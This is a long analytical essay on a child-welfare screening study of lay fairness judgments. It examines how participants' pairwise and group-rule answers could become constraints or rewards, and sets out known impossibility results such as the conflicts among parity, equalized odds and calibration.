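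The 66.7% therefore doesn't measure how many people accept one clear proposition. Cheng and colleagues recommend that future questions specify whether a rule is necessary or sufficient and whether anyone would enforce it. A question about equalized odds would also need to specify how the developer would equalize the error rates, because several participants' answers depended on the method.

### Single errors and crowded comparisons

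When participants looked for unfair treatment in the second step, some called a prediction unfair because they thought it was wrong, without comparing it with another case. S6 objected to the low-risk label on a child whose only parent was accused of substance abuse. When the researcher asked whether a similar case had prompted the objection, S6 repeated that the child had no other parent to rely on.

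S6's use of the word "unfair" is reasonable, since a child whom the county overlooks has a complaint however other children are treated. But S6 was not judging individual fairness as computer scientists define it, which requires that similar cases be treated alike. A model that wrongly labelled every such child low-risk would meet that requirement. Anyone who recorded S6's objection as a breach of individual fairness would try to fix an inconsistency, when S6 wanted a different prediction.

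Some participants also struggled when two cases differed in many ways. P1 found such comparisons tricky and thought changing only one feature at a time would make them easier. Participants' comments suggested that similar cases were easier to compare than the randomly drawn pairs. The researchers did not measure mental effort, so they cannot say how much it affected the answers.

The results on the fixed pairs partly fit this complaint. Five of the 14 pairs differed in three features, and none of these reached ten matching answers. But Pair 1 differed only in age and still divided people almost evenly. So some disagreements reflect different views about a single feature, and others may come from difficulty in weighing several at once. The tallies alone don't distinguish between these causes. Even the hardest fixed pairs were also much simpler than real files.

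### How consistent people were

Cheng and colleagues argue that participants held consistent beliefs. On average, people answered each rule question the same way for about 4.4 of the five attributes, or 87.8%. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem, because at least three of any five yes-or-no answers must match, making 60% the lowest possible score. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would average about 69%. Equalized odds also raises the average, because each person answered that question the same way for all five attributes. If all twelve people answered every question, the average for the other two rules was about 82%.

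Some participants clearly repeated an answer because they believed it. S8, for example, gave a reason for opposing equalized odds across ages and then said the reason applied regardless of identity. But someone who takes a question to be about enforcement will probably read it that way all five times, so their matching answers will reflect that reading as much as any view about the attributes.

A person can also give different answers about race and age without being inconsistent. Of the six people who wanted the model to ignore race, at most two also wanted it to ignore age. Someone who thinks that age affects a child's ability to ask for help, and that race does not, has good reason to answer differently, but this lowers the score.

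Better evidence comes from people who connected their judgments of cases and rules. S3 put the younger child first in pair 1 and later rejected statistical parity across ages for that reason. But the researchers asked about the rules in the same step as the fixed pairs, so S3 may have been remembering a recent answer as well as applying a settled belief.

Answers were much less uniform in *I think this is fair*, the credit-rating study in which Luo and colleagues gave people a wider choice of rules and had them match features with fairness metrics. Of the 26 participants in the main analysis, 20 used different metrics for different features. One person chose a different metric for each of four features, including gender and being a foreign worker. Luo and colleagues point out that the child-welfare interviews offered only three group rules and a limited set of attributes. The child-welfare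 participants could also accept or reject each rule separately and never had to choose the best one for each attribute.

The answers about race are harder to reconcile. At least ten of the twelve participants gave equal priority to two families who differed only in race, but only half wanted the model to ignore race. If the other six all wanted the model to take race into account, at least four of them must also have given the two families equal priority.

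These answers are compatible. A model that ignores race must treat the two families alike, but a model can do that and still use race in other cases. It could also give the families slightly different scores but the same label. For example, if high risk began at 18 on the 20-point scale, scores of 14 and 15 would both count as low-risk.

Some of the reasons participants gave could also reconcile the two answers. Auditing requires someone to know a family's race, even if race should never change the family's label. Someone who believes that unawareness can entrench discrimination could also want the model to know about race while insisting on equal treatment. S2 gave the two families equal priority because race carries so much social meaning in America, and saw this as a way to make sure the model treated different races equally.

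The answers are harder to reconcile for someone who wants the model to use race because it predicts risk. If race improves the prediction, two otherwise identical families should sometimes get different labels. That person would need another principle, perhaps that race may inform a prediction but never decide it. S4 counted race as one point against two, so at least one participant was prepared to give race some weight when other features also differed.

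### Other studies of the rules people prefer

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, had found that statistical parity came closest to lay people's idea of fairness. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. In each of up to 20 tests, workers saw ten imaginary people, their true outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, and chose the one they thought more discriminatory. The researchers then used software to identify which of four fairness rules best explained each worker's choices. Statistical parity fitted 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario.

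Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in setting, participants and method may explain why their result differed from that of Srivastava and colleagues. The candidate rules also differed. Srivastava and colleagues tested statistical parity against equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates (the share of high-risk labels that are wrong). Equalized odds was not one of the four, so the study could not identify people who favored it. However, when the researchers replaced statistical parity with other group rules, most workers did not clearly fit any rule in the new set, which suggests that parity was more than a default choice.

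The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. P1 thought similar rates were ideal but not essential, so answered no in the child-welfare interview. A person with the same view who was shown two equally accurate algorithms might well pick the one with unequal rates as more discriminatory, and the software would count that choice towards statistical parity.

Counting how many people in each group an algorithm labels high-risk is also easier than comparing error rates. When Srivastava and colleagues calculated the measures for participants in a smaller trial, statistical parity still fitted 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario.

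The two studies agree more closely on accuracy. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues offered people three algorithms. One was 94% accurate overall but ten points more accurate for men than for women, one was 86% accurate for both, and the third fell in between. People gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality, when mistakes could endanger a life or lead to jail than when they concerned flu symptoms or the amount of bail. Many of the child-welfare participants were also reluctant to give up accuracy for equality.

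Other research has found different preferences. In a review of earlier work, Lima and colleagues report that people preferred equal false positive rates in bail decisions and, in lending, decisions that took account of each applicant's payback rate. The same review describes the child-welfare interviews as showing that lay people prefer equal true positive and false positive rates. Eight people's answers are weak support for that general claim, and participants understood the question in three ways.

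In the credit-rating study by Luo and colleagues, participants matched features with metrics 128 times. They chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), equalized odds only ten times, and statistical parity never. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction for a person stay the same when only one feature changes. The three rule questions in the child-welfare interviews did not cover this requirement, but pairs 2, 3 and 5 tested it directly for gender and race, and at least ten of the twelve participants upheld it each time.

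## Turning comparisons of two cases into constraints or a reward

Even when ten of twelve people want two families treated alike, a developer still has to decide how a model should use that agreement. Cheng and colleagues suggest turning such answers into constraints that a retrained risk model must meet. Their suggested starting point is *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the child-welfare study. Developers could instead fit a reward to the answers, as they do with comparisons of chatbot replies.

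### From an answer to a limit on the model

Jung and colleagues believe that people often cannot describe their idea of fairness but can recognise a fair or unfair outcome in a specific case. They therefore ask about two people at a time and offer four answers: treat both the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint.

The algorithm stores each answer as ordered pairs. For call screening, let f(x) be the probability that the model labels case x high-risk, and let the pair (x, x′) record the demand that x′ be at least as likely as x to get that label. The five answers in the child-welfare interviews then convert like this:

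| Answer | Ordered pairs | Limit on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases should get the same label | (A, B) and (B, A) | f(A) = f(B) |
| Only A should be labelled high-risk | (B, A) | f(A) ≥ f(B) |
| Only B should be labelled high-risk | (A, B) | f(B) ≥ f(A) |
| Not comfortable answering | None | None |
| No opinion | None | None |

These limits are weaker than what the participants asked for. In pair 6, all twelve wanted only the case with the more serious allegation labelled high-risk. A model that ignored allegations and gave both cases the same score would still comply, because the limit only rules out scoring the less serious case higher. The limits also apply to probabilities, whereas participants were asked about labels. If the model picks at random between a classifier that flags only family A and one that flags only family B, each family has a 50% chance of being labelled high-risk.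 This meets the formula's condition for equal treatment, although the two families never get the same label.

Jung and colleagues do not require anyone's answers to be consistent. If a person ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, no set of rewards can fit all three answers. Treated as constraints, the same answers give f(A) ≥ f(B) ≥ f(C) ≥ f(A), which the model can satisfy by scoring all three cases equally, even though the person never asked for equal treatment.

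### The least error within the limits

The algorithm looks for the model with the fewest errors that stays within the limits, where an error is a disagreement with the recorded outcome. Because meeting every limit exactly is impractical, Jung and colleagues add two tolerances, γ (gamma) and η (eta). In slightly simplified notation, the problem is to minimise the error rate of f, subject to

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ γ + α(x, x′) for every ordered pair (x, x′), and

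(1/m) · Σ w(x, x′) · α(x, x′) ≤ η.

The first tolerance, γ, is how far two cases may be in the wrong order before the gap counts as a violation. For each pair, α is the amount by which the gap exceeds γ, or zero if it does not, and w is the share of people who demanded that order. The second tolerance, η, caps the average of α weighted by w over the m ordered pairs that people considered.

Jung and colleagues illustrate η with tennis. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final, the player James Blake tweeted that he had said worse without a penalty. Suppose half of a panel thinks umpires should treat Williams at least as well as Blake, and 70% think they should treat her at least as well as John McEnroe. Williams escapes a penalty 50% of the time, Blake 80% and McEnroe 90%. Three players make six ordered pairs, so with γ = 0 the weighted average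 is

(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.43 / 6 ≈ 0.0717.

If η is 0.07, the umpires have exceeded the limit, but a small change would bring them within it. If Williams escaped a penalty 51% of the time, the average would fall to 0.0697, although she would still be 29 points behind Blake and 39 behind McEnroe. Raising γ to 0.1 would also be enough, because only the part of each gap above ten points would count, and the average would be about 0.052. Whoever chooses the tolerances therefore decides how much the panel's views matter. Researchers did not ask participants about tolerances in the child-welfare interviews, but they can ask such questions, as in the credit-rating study where people used a slider to set acceptable gaps.

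The weights also favour equal treatment. In pair 14, five participants put the younger boy first, three put the older girl first and four wanted equal priority. Those four count as wanting each child to score at least as high as the other, so nine people wanted the boy to score at least as high as the girl, and seven wanted the reverse. Only equal scores violate none of these demands, even though just a third of the participants asked for equal priority.

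To solve the problem, Jung and colleagues set up a game between two parts of the software, a learner that chooses a model and a second player that sets a price for violating each constraint. In each round:

- the second player announces its prices;
- the learner picks the model with the lowest total of errors and charges;
- the second player raises the prices of the constraints that this model violated most.

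The learner can use ordinary training software, because the weights on the constraints only change the penalty for labelling each case high-risk. Requiring one child to score at least as high as another lowers the penalty for the first child and raises it for the second. The final model draws at random from the models of all the rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that this mixture comes close to the lowest error possible under the constraints if the learner finds the best model in every round. In their experiments, the learner used a shortcut that does not guarantee finding the best model, but training settled within about 1,000 rounds.

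A developer who includes unfairness as a penalty in a reward sets the penalty's weight in advance, and training will accept unfairness whenever the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on unfairness, and the software raises the weight until the limit is met.

### What 43 students' answers did to a model

Jung and colleagues tried the algorithm on records linked to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had gathered the records, which cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Of the 5,829 people with complete records, 46% were arrested again within two years.

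Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 randomly chosen pairs of defendants and said whether the model should treat the two equally. The students could see each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge, but not whether the person was arrested again. Together they produced 1,432 constraints. They could answer only "equally" or "not", so the study did not test one-sided demands such as putting one case ahead of the other.

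The researchers then trained models on each student's constraints separately, with η at zero, so that no constrained pair could differ by more than γ. Without constraints, the most accurate model was wrong 32% of the time. With the strictest constraints, the error rate reached 50%. A model that predicted no new arrest for anyone would satisfy every constraint and be wrong only 46% of the time, so some students' constraints left the records with no predictive value.

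Meeting other students' demands reduced accuracy only slightly. With γ at 0.3, the number of constraints a student chose correlated with error at about 0.69, but error still varied by nearly eight percentage points among students who chose around 16 constraints. Error correlated less strongly, at about 0.49, with the number of constrained pairs in which only one person had a new arrest, even though a model that gives both people the same label must be wrong about one of them.

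The researchers also pooled all 1,432 constraints and let the algorithm choose which ones to violate. It could match the unconstrained model's 32% error rate with an average violation of roughly 25%, so they conclude that about a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. But a small violation of every constraint could produce the same average. Their conclusion holds if the most accurate model gives each person a definite label, because it then either meets a constraint or breaks it completely. In that case, the model already treated about three quarters of the pairs as the students wished.

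A large η lets the algorithm drop the constraints that reduce accuracy most, which may be the ones people care about most. In call screening, accuracy would mean agreement with past court decisions to remove children. A participant who thinks those decisions were biased may therefore state a constraint that conflicts with the records, and the algorithm would be likely to drop it.

The students were not affected by COMPAS. Jung and colleagues stress this and offer the study as a template for work with people who are, such as prison inmates. They also measured results only on the records they had used for training. They prove that fairness carries over to new cases, but the proof assumes a large number of randomly drawn pairs. Cheng and colleagues had 14 pairs, which they selected so that particular features varied.

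Cheng and colleagues also name a method that starts from objections to a model's predictions. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020), an auditor reports pairs that the model has treated unfairly, without having to define similarity, and the algorithm keeps both errors and reported violations low. The method suits the second step of the interviews, in which participants searched the model's predictions for unfair ones. In the later *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), a violation also includes which of the two people received the higher prediction.

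### The same answers as a reward

A developer who wanted a reward instead would use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the share of people who prefer A into a difference between the rewards for A and B. A choice of A or B fits the formula directly, but "same label" does not because each training record needs a preferred option and a rejected one.

Many datasets avoid the problem by never offering a tie. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), this is because indifference seems to convey no useful information about the two options. Other developers record ties and then drop them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) made 3,600 comparisons and kept only the 1,220 with a strict preference.

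Dropping ties from the child-welfare answers would remove the participants' strong agreement on equal treatment in the three pairs that differed only in race or gender. Suppose that in pair 3, where only race differs, ten people want the same label and two put the Black family first. Without the ties, both remaining people prefer the same family, so the fitted difference between the two families' rewards grows without limit unless the developer restrains it. The model would learn to treat race as decisive even though nearly everyone agreed that race alone should not matter. If the developer instead counts each tie as half a vote for each family, the Black family gets seven votes out of twelve and the fitted difference is only 0.34, though still not zero.

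This effect is milder in real data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' replies. Among pairs of chatbots with many votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%. For closely matched chatbots, counting ties as half votes reduced the better one's estimated lead from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the number of judgments needed to detect it from 186 to 300.

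An extended version of the Bradley–Terry model gives ties a separate probability. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports better results with it. However, the researchers had no preference data in which people had marked ties themselves, because such data are expensive to collect.

Even the extended model treats a tie as a sign that two rewards are close, which is not what the child-welfare participants meant. Someone who wants two families to get the same label would object if the labels differed, whereas someone who is indifferent between two chatbot replies does not mind which one appears. If the two families have equal rewards, a system that could investigate only one of them could toss a coin without lowering its reward. Using a reward therefore turns the demand for equal treatment into indifference, while a constraint preserves that demand within its tolerances.

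Neither method preserves the answers "not comfortable answering" and "no opinion", although they differ from a tie and from each other. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) distinguishes indifference, when two options are equivalent, from incomparability, when a person has no preference but doesn't consider them equivalent. Its method learns several rewards instead of one, so that two options can each be better in some respect. "Not comfortable answering" may indicate incomparability or an objection to the question.

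If the interviews had not allowed "no opinion", some participants who had none would probably have picked a case anyway, and their answers would have looked like any others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of behavioural research to argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that when people attend to only part of what they are comparing, a weak preference may reflect a hard comparison rather than indifference. P1, who found pairs with several differences tricky, might have given answers of this kind.

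Under the constraint method, the model does whatever reduces its errors wherever nobody has set a limit. A participant who stays silent because they are uncomfortable with an algorithm ranking two families therefore leaves the model free to rank them.

### Why comparisons leave the outcome open

The county can give two families the same label by investigating both or neither, and comparing the families does not show which would be right. Jung and colleagues left this open on purpose, because they think fairness is about whether outcomes are equal and justice is about whether they are correct. They retell a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police hit during protests at Columbia University in the 1960s. He reportedly said that this was unjust, because he had not provoked them, but not unfair, because they were doing the same to everyone else.

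Pairwise comparisons alone don't set a cutoff, whether they are turned into constraints or a reward. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that a reward model learns only how to rank options, so it needs a separate cutoff. The constraint method uses recorded outcomes instead. A model that labels no child high-risk meets every pairwise constraint and is penalized only for its errors against those records.

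Neither method can use S6's objection to the low-risk label on a child whose only parent faced an allegation of substance abuse, because S6 was judging a single case. Developers could collect judgments of single cases as well. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) suggests that existing records of people's absolute judgments may be easier to use than new comparisons. But in call screening, the existing records are screeners' past decisions, which include the racial gap that first raised questions of fairness.

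### Learning similarity from three cases at a time

Individual fairness requires a distance between cases, and setting sliders is a demanding way to supply one. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn the distance from questions of the form "is case i more like case j or case k?" They use a Mahalanobis distance, a more general form of the weighted distance in the child-welfare interface:

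d(x, x′) = √( (x − x′)ᵀ K (x − x′) ).

Here K is a square table of weights. The entries on its diagonal work like the sliders, one for each feature. Each of the other entries covers two features, so a difference in age can count for more or less when the number of referrals differs too. The probability that a person calls j the closer case is

P(j is closer) = σ( d²(i, k) − d²(i, j) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with squared distances in place of rewards. The earlier example compared a four-year-old with one referral to case A (a six-year-old with five referrals) and case B (a 14-year-old with one). If a person's weights are 3 for age and 1 for referrals, the squared distances are 0.19 to A and 0.75 to B, and the person calls A closer about 64% of the time. If the weights are reversed, the squared distances are 0.49 and 0.25, and the person calls A closer about 44% of the time. Given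 enough answers, the software can infer the weights.

The method adjusts K in small steps that make the answers more probable. If it starts from a poor estimate, it can settle on a wrong K. Olson and colleagues therefore first use a ranking method to estimate the distances between all the cases, and calculate an initial K from these distances. They prove that the result approaches the true K as the numbers of cases and steps grow.

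The proof relies on several assumptions:

- people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula;
- one true K lies behind all the answers;
- K has low rank, meaning that only a few combinations of features matter;
- the cases are independent draws from a distribution without too many extreme values;
- the distances between cases are not all nearly the same.

The researchers generated the answers in their experiments from the formula itself, so the experiments do not test whether people meet these assumptions. They used artificial data and real datasets on employment, credit card default and diabetes, with a randomly generated K for each. The software recovered K, and a model trained to be fair under the estimated distance was almost as fair under the true one, with a difference of less than 1%. But the software used more than 400,000 answers for each artificial dataset, because each had 120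 cases and the researchers included every possible question about three cases with a probability of one half. Twelve participants would have to answer about 35,000 questions each to match that.

Like the interface's sliders, the Mahalanobis distance cannot make a child's age count for more when the alleged perpetrator is unrelated to the child. It depends only on how two cases differ, so a given age gap counts the same whether both cases involve a relative or neither does. To capture this interaction, a developer would have to add a feature that combines age and relationship.

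Olson and colleagues connect their method to the training of AI systems. In some robotics and computer-vision work, people judge which of two things is more like a third, and learning a distance from their answers serves as reward modelling. A distance becomes a reward only when someone also supplies a target, such as a good demonstration for a robot to imitate. Child-welfare screening has no such target, so a learned distance cannot rank cases by urgency, though it can help a developer check that the model treats similar cases alike.

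### From a card to a full record

All these methods have to extend a judgment about the few features on a card to real cases with more than 100 attributes. In pair 4, the two families differed only in their use of public assistance. S8 noted that families need assistance for various reasons, and that depending on the reason, it could protect a child or be a sign that the family is struggling. The cards did not give the reason, but some of the attributes the researchers left out might hint at it.

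When a participant puts the family on public assistance, case A, before case B, Cheng and colleagues point out that this could mean that cases like A should score higher on average, or that a typical case like A should score higher. The two readings can conflict. Suppose ten families match card A, nine with a score of 20% and one with a score of 90%, and every family matching card B has a score of 25%. The average for A is 27%, which satisfies the first reading, but the typical A family scores lower than any B family, which violates the second. A developer could also require every A family to score at least as high as every B family, but then information missing from the cards could never reverse the order.

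Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, apply a small number of judgments to many cases by using a fairness graph, which links pairs of cases that deserve similar treatment. Their software learns a new description of each case that keeps both linked cases and cases with similar data close together. It calculates this description from a case's ordinary attributes, so it also works for cases nobody has judged.

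In one test, researchers used data on 1,993 US neighbourhoods with 142 features each, and linked those that residents had rated similarly for safety. When they used ratings for only 10% of the training neighbourhoods, consistency between linked neighbourhoods in new data was 59%, compared with 68% when they used all the ratings. So a few judgments can generalise to new cases even when each case has many features.

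However, the residents had lived in the neighbourhoods they rated, while the child-welfare participants knew only what was on the cards. A fairness graph records only which cases are alike, not which should come first, and Lahoti and colleagues assume that the people judging broadly agree. In another test, on COMPAS data, they used the commercial tool's own scores to rank defendants within racial groups and linked people of similar rank, without collecting new human judgments.

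### Help or investigation

In the interviews, "prioritise A" meant that only case A should be labelled high-risk. One participant, S4, seems to have understood prioritising as offering help. S4 wanted the model to prioritise people of colour over white people, reasoning that a fair system should direct help to those known to need it. But in Allegheny County, a high-risk label makes an investigation more likely, which can lead to services or to the child's removal.

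Jung and colleagues' method requires everyone to agree which outcome is better. That is easy in tennis, where every player would rather avoid a penalty. In call screening, suppose S4 wants the county to treat a family of colour, A, at least as well as an otherwise identical white family, B. The constraint is f(A) ≥ f(B) if a high-risk label means help, but f(A) ≤ f(B) if it means an unwelcome investigation. In a reward model, this change also reverses which family should have the higher reward.

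A developer who took S4's answers literally could therefore send more investigators to families of colour, in a county where more than half of referrals already involve a Black child. Collecting more answers to the same question would not correct the mistake. Explaining the procedure might not settle the matter either, because an investigation can both protect a child and burden the parents.

A demand that two cases get the same label avoids this problem because it imposes both inequalities at once, so reversing them changes nothing. The problem therefore doesn't affect the participants' strong agreement about race and gender in pairs 2, 3 and 5, but it does affect their choices in pairs 6 and 7, where nearly everyone put one case first. A researcher repeating the interviews could ask separately which family a caseworker should visit first and which should be offered voluntary help. Only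 the answers to the first question would belong in a model that recommends investigations.

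## Why rules about groups do not fit a reward for each decision

Statistical parity and equalized odds are rules about proportions, but a model labels families one at a time. When the county flags a family (labels it high-risk), whether the decision fits with parity depends on how many other families it flags. A developer who wants to reward each decision separately therefore cannot tell from the decision alone whether the rule holds.

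### A short proof

Suppose the county receives two calls, one about a family in group A and one about a family in group B. Flagging the family in group A earns a reward of r_A, flagging the family in group B earns r_B, and leaving a family unflagged earns nothing. The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the two decisions.

| Families flagged | Total reward | Equal rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | r_A + r_B | Yes |
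| Neither | 0 | Yes |
| Only A | r_A | No |
| Only B | r_B | No |

A reward that expressed statistical parity would rank flagging both A and B, or neither, above flagging only one of them. Let r_A and r_B be the rewards for flagging A and B, with 0 for not flagging. Flagging both must score higher than flagging only B, so r_A + r_B > r_B, which makes r_A positive. Flagging neither must also score higher than flagging only A, so 0 > r_A, which contradicts the first result by making r_A negative.

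The same two comparisons lead to the same contradiction for larger groups, with r_A as the total reward for flagging every case in group A. This holds even if each family has its own reward based on everything in its file. The proof also applies when a participant demands that two particular families get the same label, so a reward could represent that demand only as indifference.

A system trained on a fixed reward may still satisfy parity by accident. If r_A and r_B are both positive, it will flag both families. But the total reward is also higher for flagging one family than for flagging neither, so if the county could investigate only one, the system would flag only one.

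In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that for some tasks, no Markov reward ranks all the acceptable ways of behaving above all the unacceptable ones. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and what the system does in it, not on what happened earlier. In one of their examples, a system faces two situations with the same two actions available, and it must take a different action in each. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable behaviours optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Parity is the same task with the two actions swapped in one situation, so it accepts only the same action in both.

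Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no matching reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable behaviours grew less alike. Parity accepts behaviours that are as different as possible, because flagging everyone and flagging no one both comply. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express three classes of task, including those with several objectives.

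The proof assumes that the total is a sum of separate rewards, so a developer could avoid its conclusion by rewarding a whole year's decisions at once, with a penalty for any gap between the groups. But a single penalty at the end of the year would not show which of thousands of decisions to change. The developer could instead include running totals in the description of each case, so that a flag earns more when the family's group has had few flags so far. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on history, partly because they become much harder to learn as the history lengthens. In call screening, such rewards would also make a family's label depend on who else had called that month, so two identical families could get different labels.

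### Enforcing a group rule through prices

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, keep the group rule as a constraint and use software to find the penalties that enforce it. The software uses the kind of game described earlier for pairwise constraints, in which one player picks a model and the other sets penalties for violations. For statistical parity, the penalty for violations becomes an extra penalty for each flag, which depends on the family's group.

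With two groups, the derivation takes a few lines. Let the learner minimise

error rate + λ · (flag rate in A − flag rate in B),

where λ is the price of the gap. Among n cases, of which n_A are in group A and n_B in group B, one more mistake raises the error rate by 1/n. One more flag in group A raises that group's rate by 1/n_A and so adds λ/n_A, while one more flag in group B subtracts λ/n_B. Multiplying everything by n sets the cost of a mistake at 1. A flag then carries an extra cost δ of

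δ_A = λ / p_A in group A and δ_B = −λ / p_B in group B,

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all cases. If λ is positive, each flag in group A costs something and each flag in group B earns a discount.

These penalties set a different cutoff for each group. For a family with probability q of being truly high-risk, flagging has an expected penalty of (1 − q) + δ, and not flagging has an expected penalty of q. Flagging therefore has the lower expected penalty when q > (1 + δ)/2. If δ is 0 for every group, the cutoff is 50% for everyone. Setting δ to 0.2 for a group raises its cutoff to 60%, and setting it to −0.2 lowers the cutoff to 40%.

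The prices depend on the population. Suppose that risks in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and those in group B evenly from 0 to 80%. The base rates are then 50% and 40%, and a model that only minimises errors flags 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B. The first row of the table shows the prices that make the rates equal with the fewest errors. The other rows show the prices when group B's base rate falls to 30% (risks from 0 to 60%) and when group A becomes three times as large as group B.

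| Population | Extra cost in A | Extra cost in B | Cutoffs for A and B | Flagged in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates 50% and 40%, equal sizes | 0.11 | −0.11 | 56% and 44% | 44% |
| Base rates 50% and 30%, equal sizes | 0.25 | −0.25 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Base rates 50% and 40%, A three times as large | 0.05 | −0.16 | 53% and 42% | 47% |

A developer who kept the first row's prices after group B's base rate fell would flag 44% of group A and 26% of group B. If only the group sizes changed, the old prices would still produce equal rates, but the model would make more mistakes than necessary. The prices therefore depend on the rule and the population, not on how much anyone values parity, and the software has to recalculate them when the population changes. In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments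 without any single reward suiting all of them.

The penalties in the table are also consistent with the proof. With the first row's penalties, the best model satisfies parity, but the reward does not rank every model that satisfies parity above every model that breaks it. For example, a model that flagged nobody would satisfy parity but be wrong about 45% of cases. The reward ranks it well below the most accurate model, which breaks parity and is wrong about 27%.

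Equalized odds works the same way, except that the added penalty depends on a case's true risk as well as its group. The developer therefore needs records of true risk. For the AFST, the nearest substitute is a record of whether a court removed the child.

Agarwal and colleagues tested both rules on four datasets, including the COMPAS records. Their method and most of the others they tested removed much of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on Dutch census data. The method needs each person's group only during training. A model could therefore leave race out of its inputs, as unawareness requires, even though its developers used race to set the costs in training.

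### When two group rules conflict

Adjusting the reward for each decision can enforce one rule about groups, but it cannot satisfy rules that contradict each other. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 cases, with 40 high-risk cases in A and 20 in B. In both groups, the model flags 75% of the high-risk cases and wrongly flags 25% of the low-risk ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk cases | 40 | 20 |
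| High-risk cases flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Low-risk cases flagged | 15 | 20 |
| All cases flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 43% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, and the model classifies 75 cases correctly in each group. Statistical parity fails because the model flags 45 cases in group A and 35 in group B. Flags are also less accurate in group B, where fewer than half of the flagged families are truly high-risk, compared with two in three in group A.

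A model can satisfy both parity and equalized odds here only if it is as likely to flag a low-risk family as a high-risk one, which makes it useless. Under equalized odds, it flags the same share T of high-risk cases and the same share F of low-risk cases in both groups. Its flag rates are then 0.4T + 0.6F in group A and 0.2T + 0.8F in group B. Parity requires these rates to be equal, which happens only when T = F.

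Eight of the twelve participants in the child-welfare interviews supported equalized odds for every attribute, and Cheng and colleagues report that seven supported statistical parity for the child's gender, so at least three supported both. If girls and boys differ in their rates of true risk, no model that does better than chance can satisfy both rules. The interviewers asked about the rules one at a time and never told participants that accepting one might rule out another.

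The third measure in the example, the share of flags that are correct, leads to a better-known conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a formula that links it to the error rates:

FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the group's base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across the groups. In the example, suppose the developer wants 67% of flags to be correct in group B, as in group A, while still flagging 75% of group B's high-risk children. The formula gives a false positive rate of about 9% in group B, against 25% in group A. A low-risk family in group A would be more than two and a half times as likely to be mistakenly flagged as one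 in group B.

Chouldechova used this formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk labels were equally likely to be correct for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

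Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, which is closer to the county's 20-point scale. They consider three conditions:

- among people with a given score, the share who are truly high-risk matches that score in each group (calibration);
- truly high-risk people have the same average score in each group;
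- truly low-risk people have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however someone arrives at the scores, so call screeners working without software would face the same limits.

The base rates in these results come from the records. If courts remove children from one group more readily than from another with the same true risk, the recorded base rates will differ and the rules will conflict when applied to those records. Better records, but not a better algorithm, could remove this kind of conflict.

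### Participants' qualifications

Many participants attached conditions to their yes or no. Some of these conditions fit into the mathematics more easily than the rules themselves.

| What participants wanted | Form it can take | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No group's accuracy should fall | Constraint | What gives way if no model complies |
| More accuracy for those most at risk | Weight or priority | Which errors count, and who is most at risk |
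| Parity as a goal but not a mandate | Tolerance or tie-break | How large a gap to accept |
| Labels that match demographic data | Constraint | Which data to trust |
| No training towards a number | None | Who monitors the gap instead |
| A judgment that depends on why a gap exists | None | Who investigates the cause |

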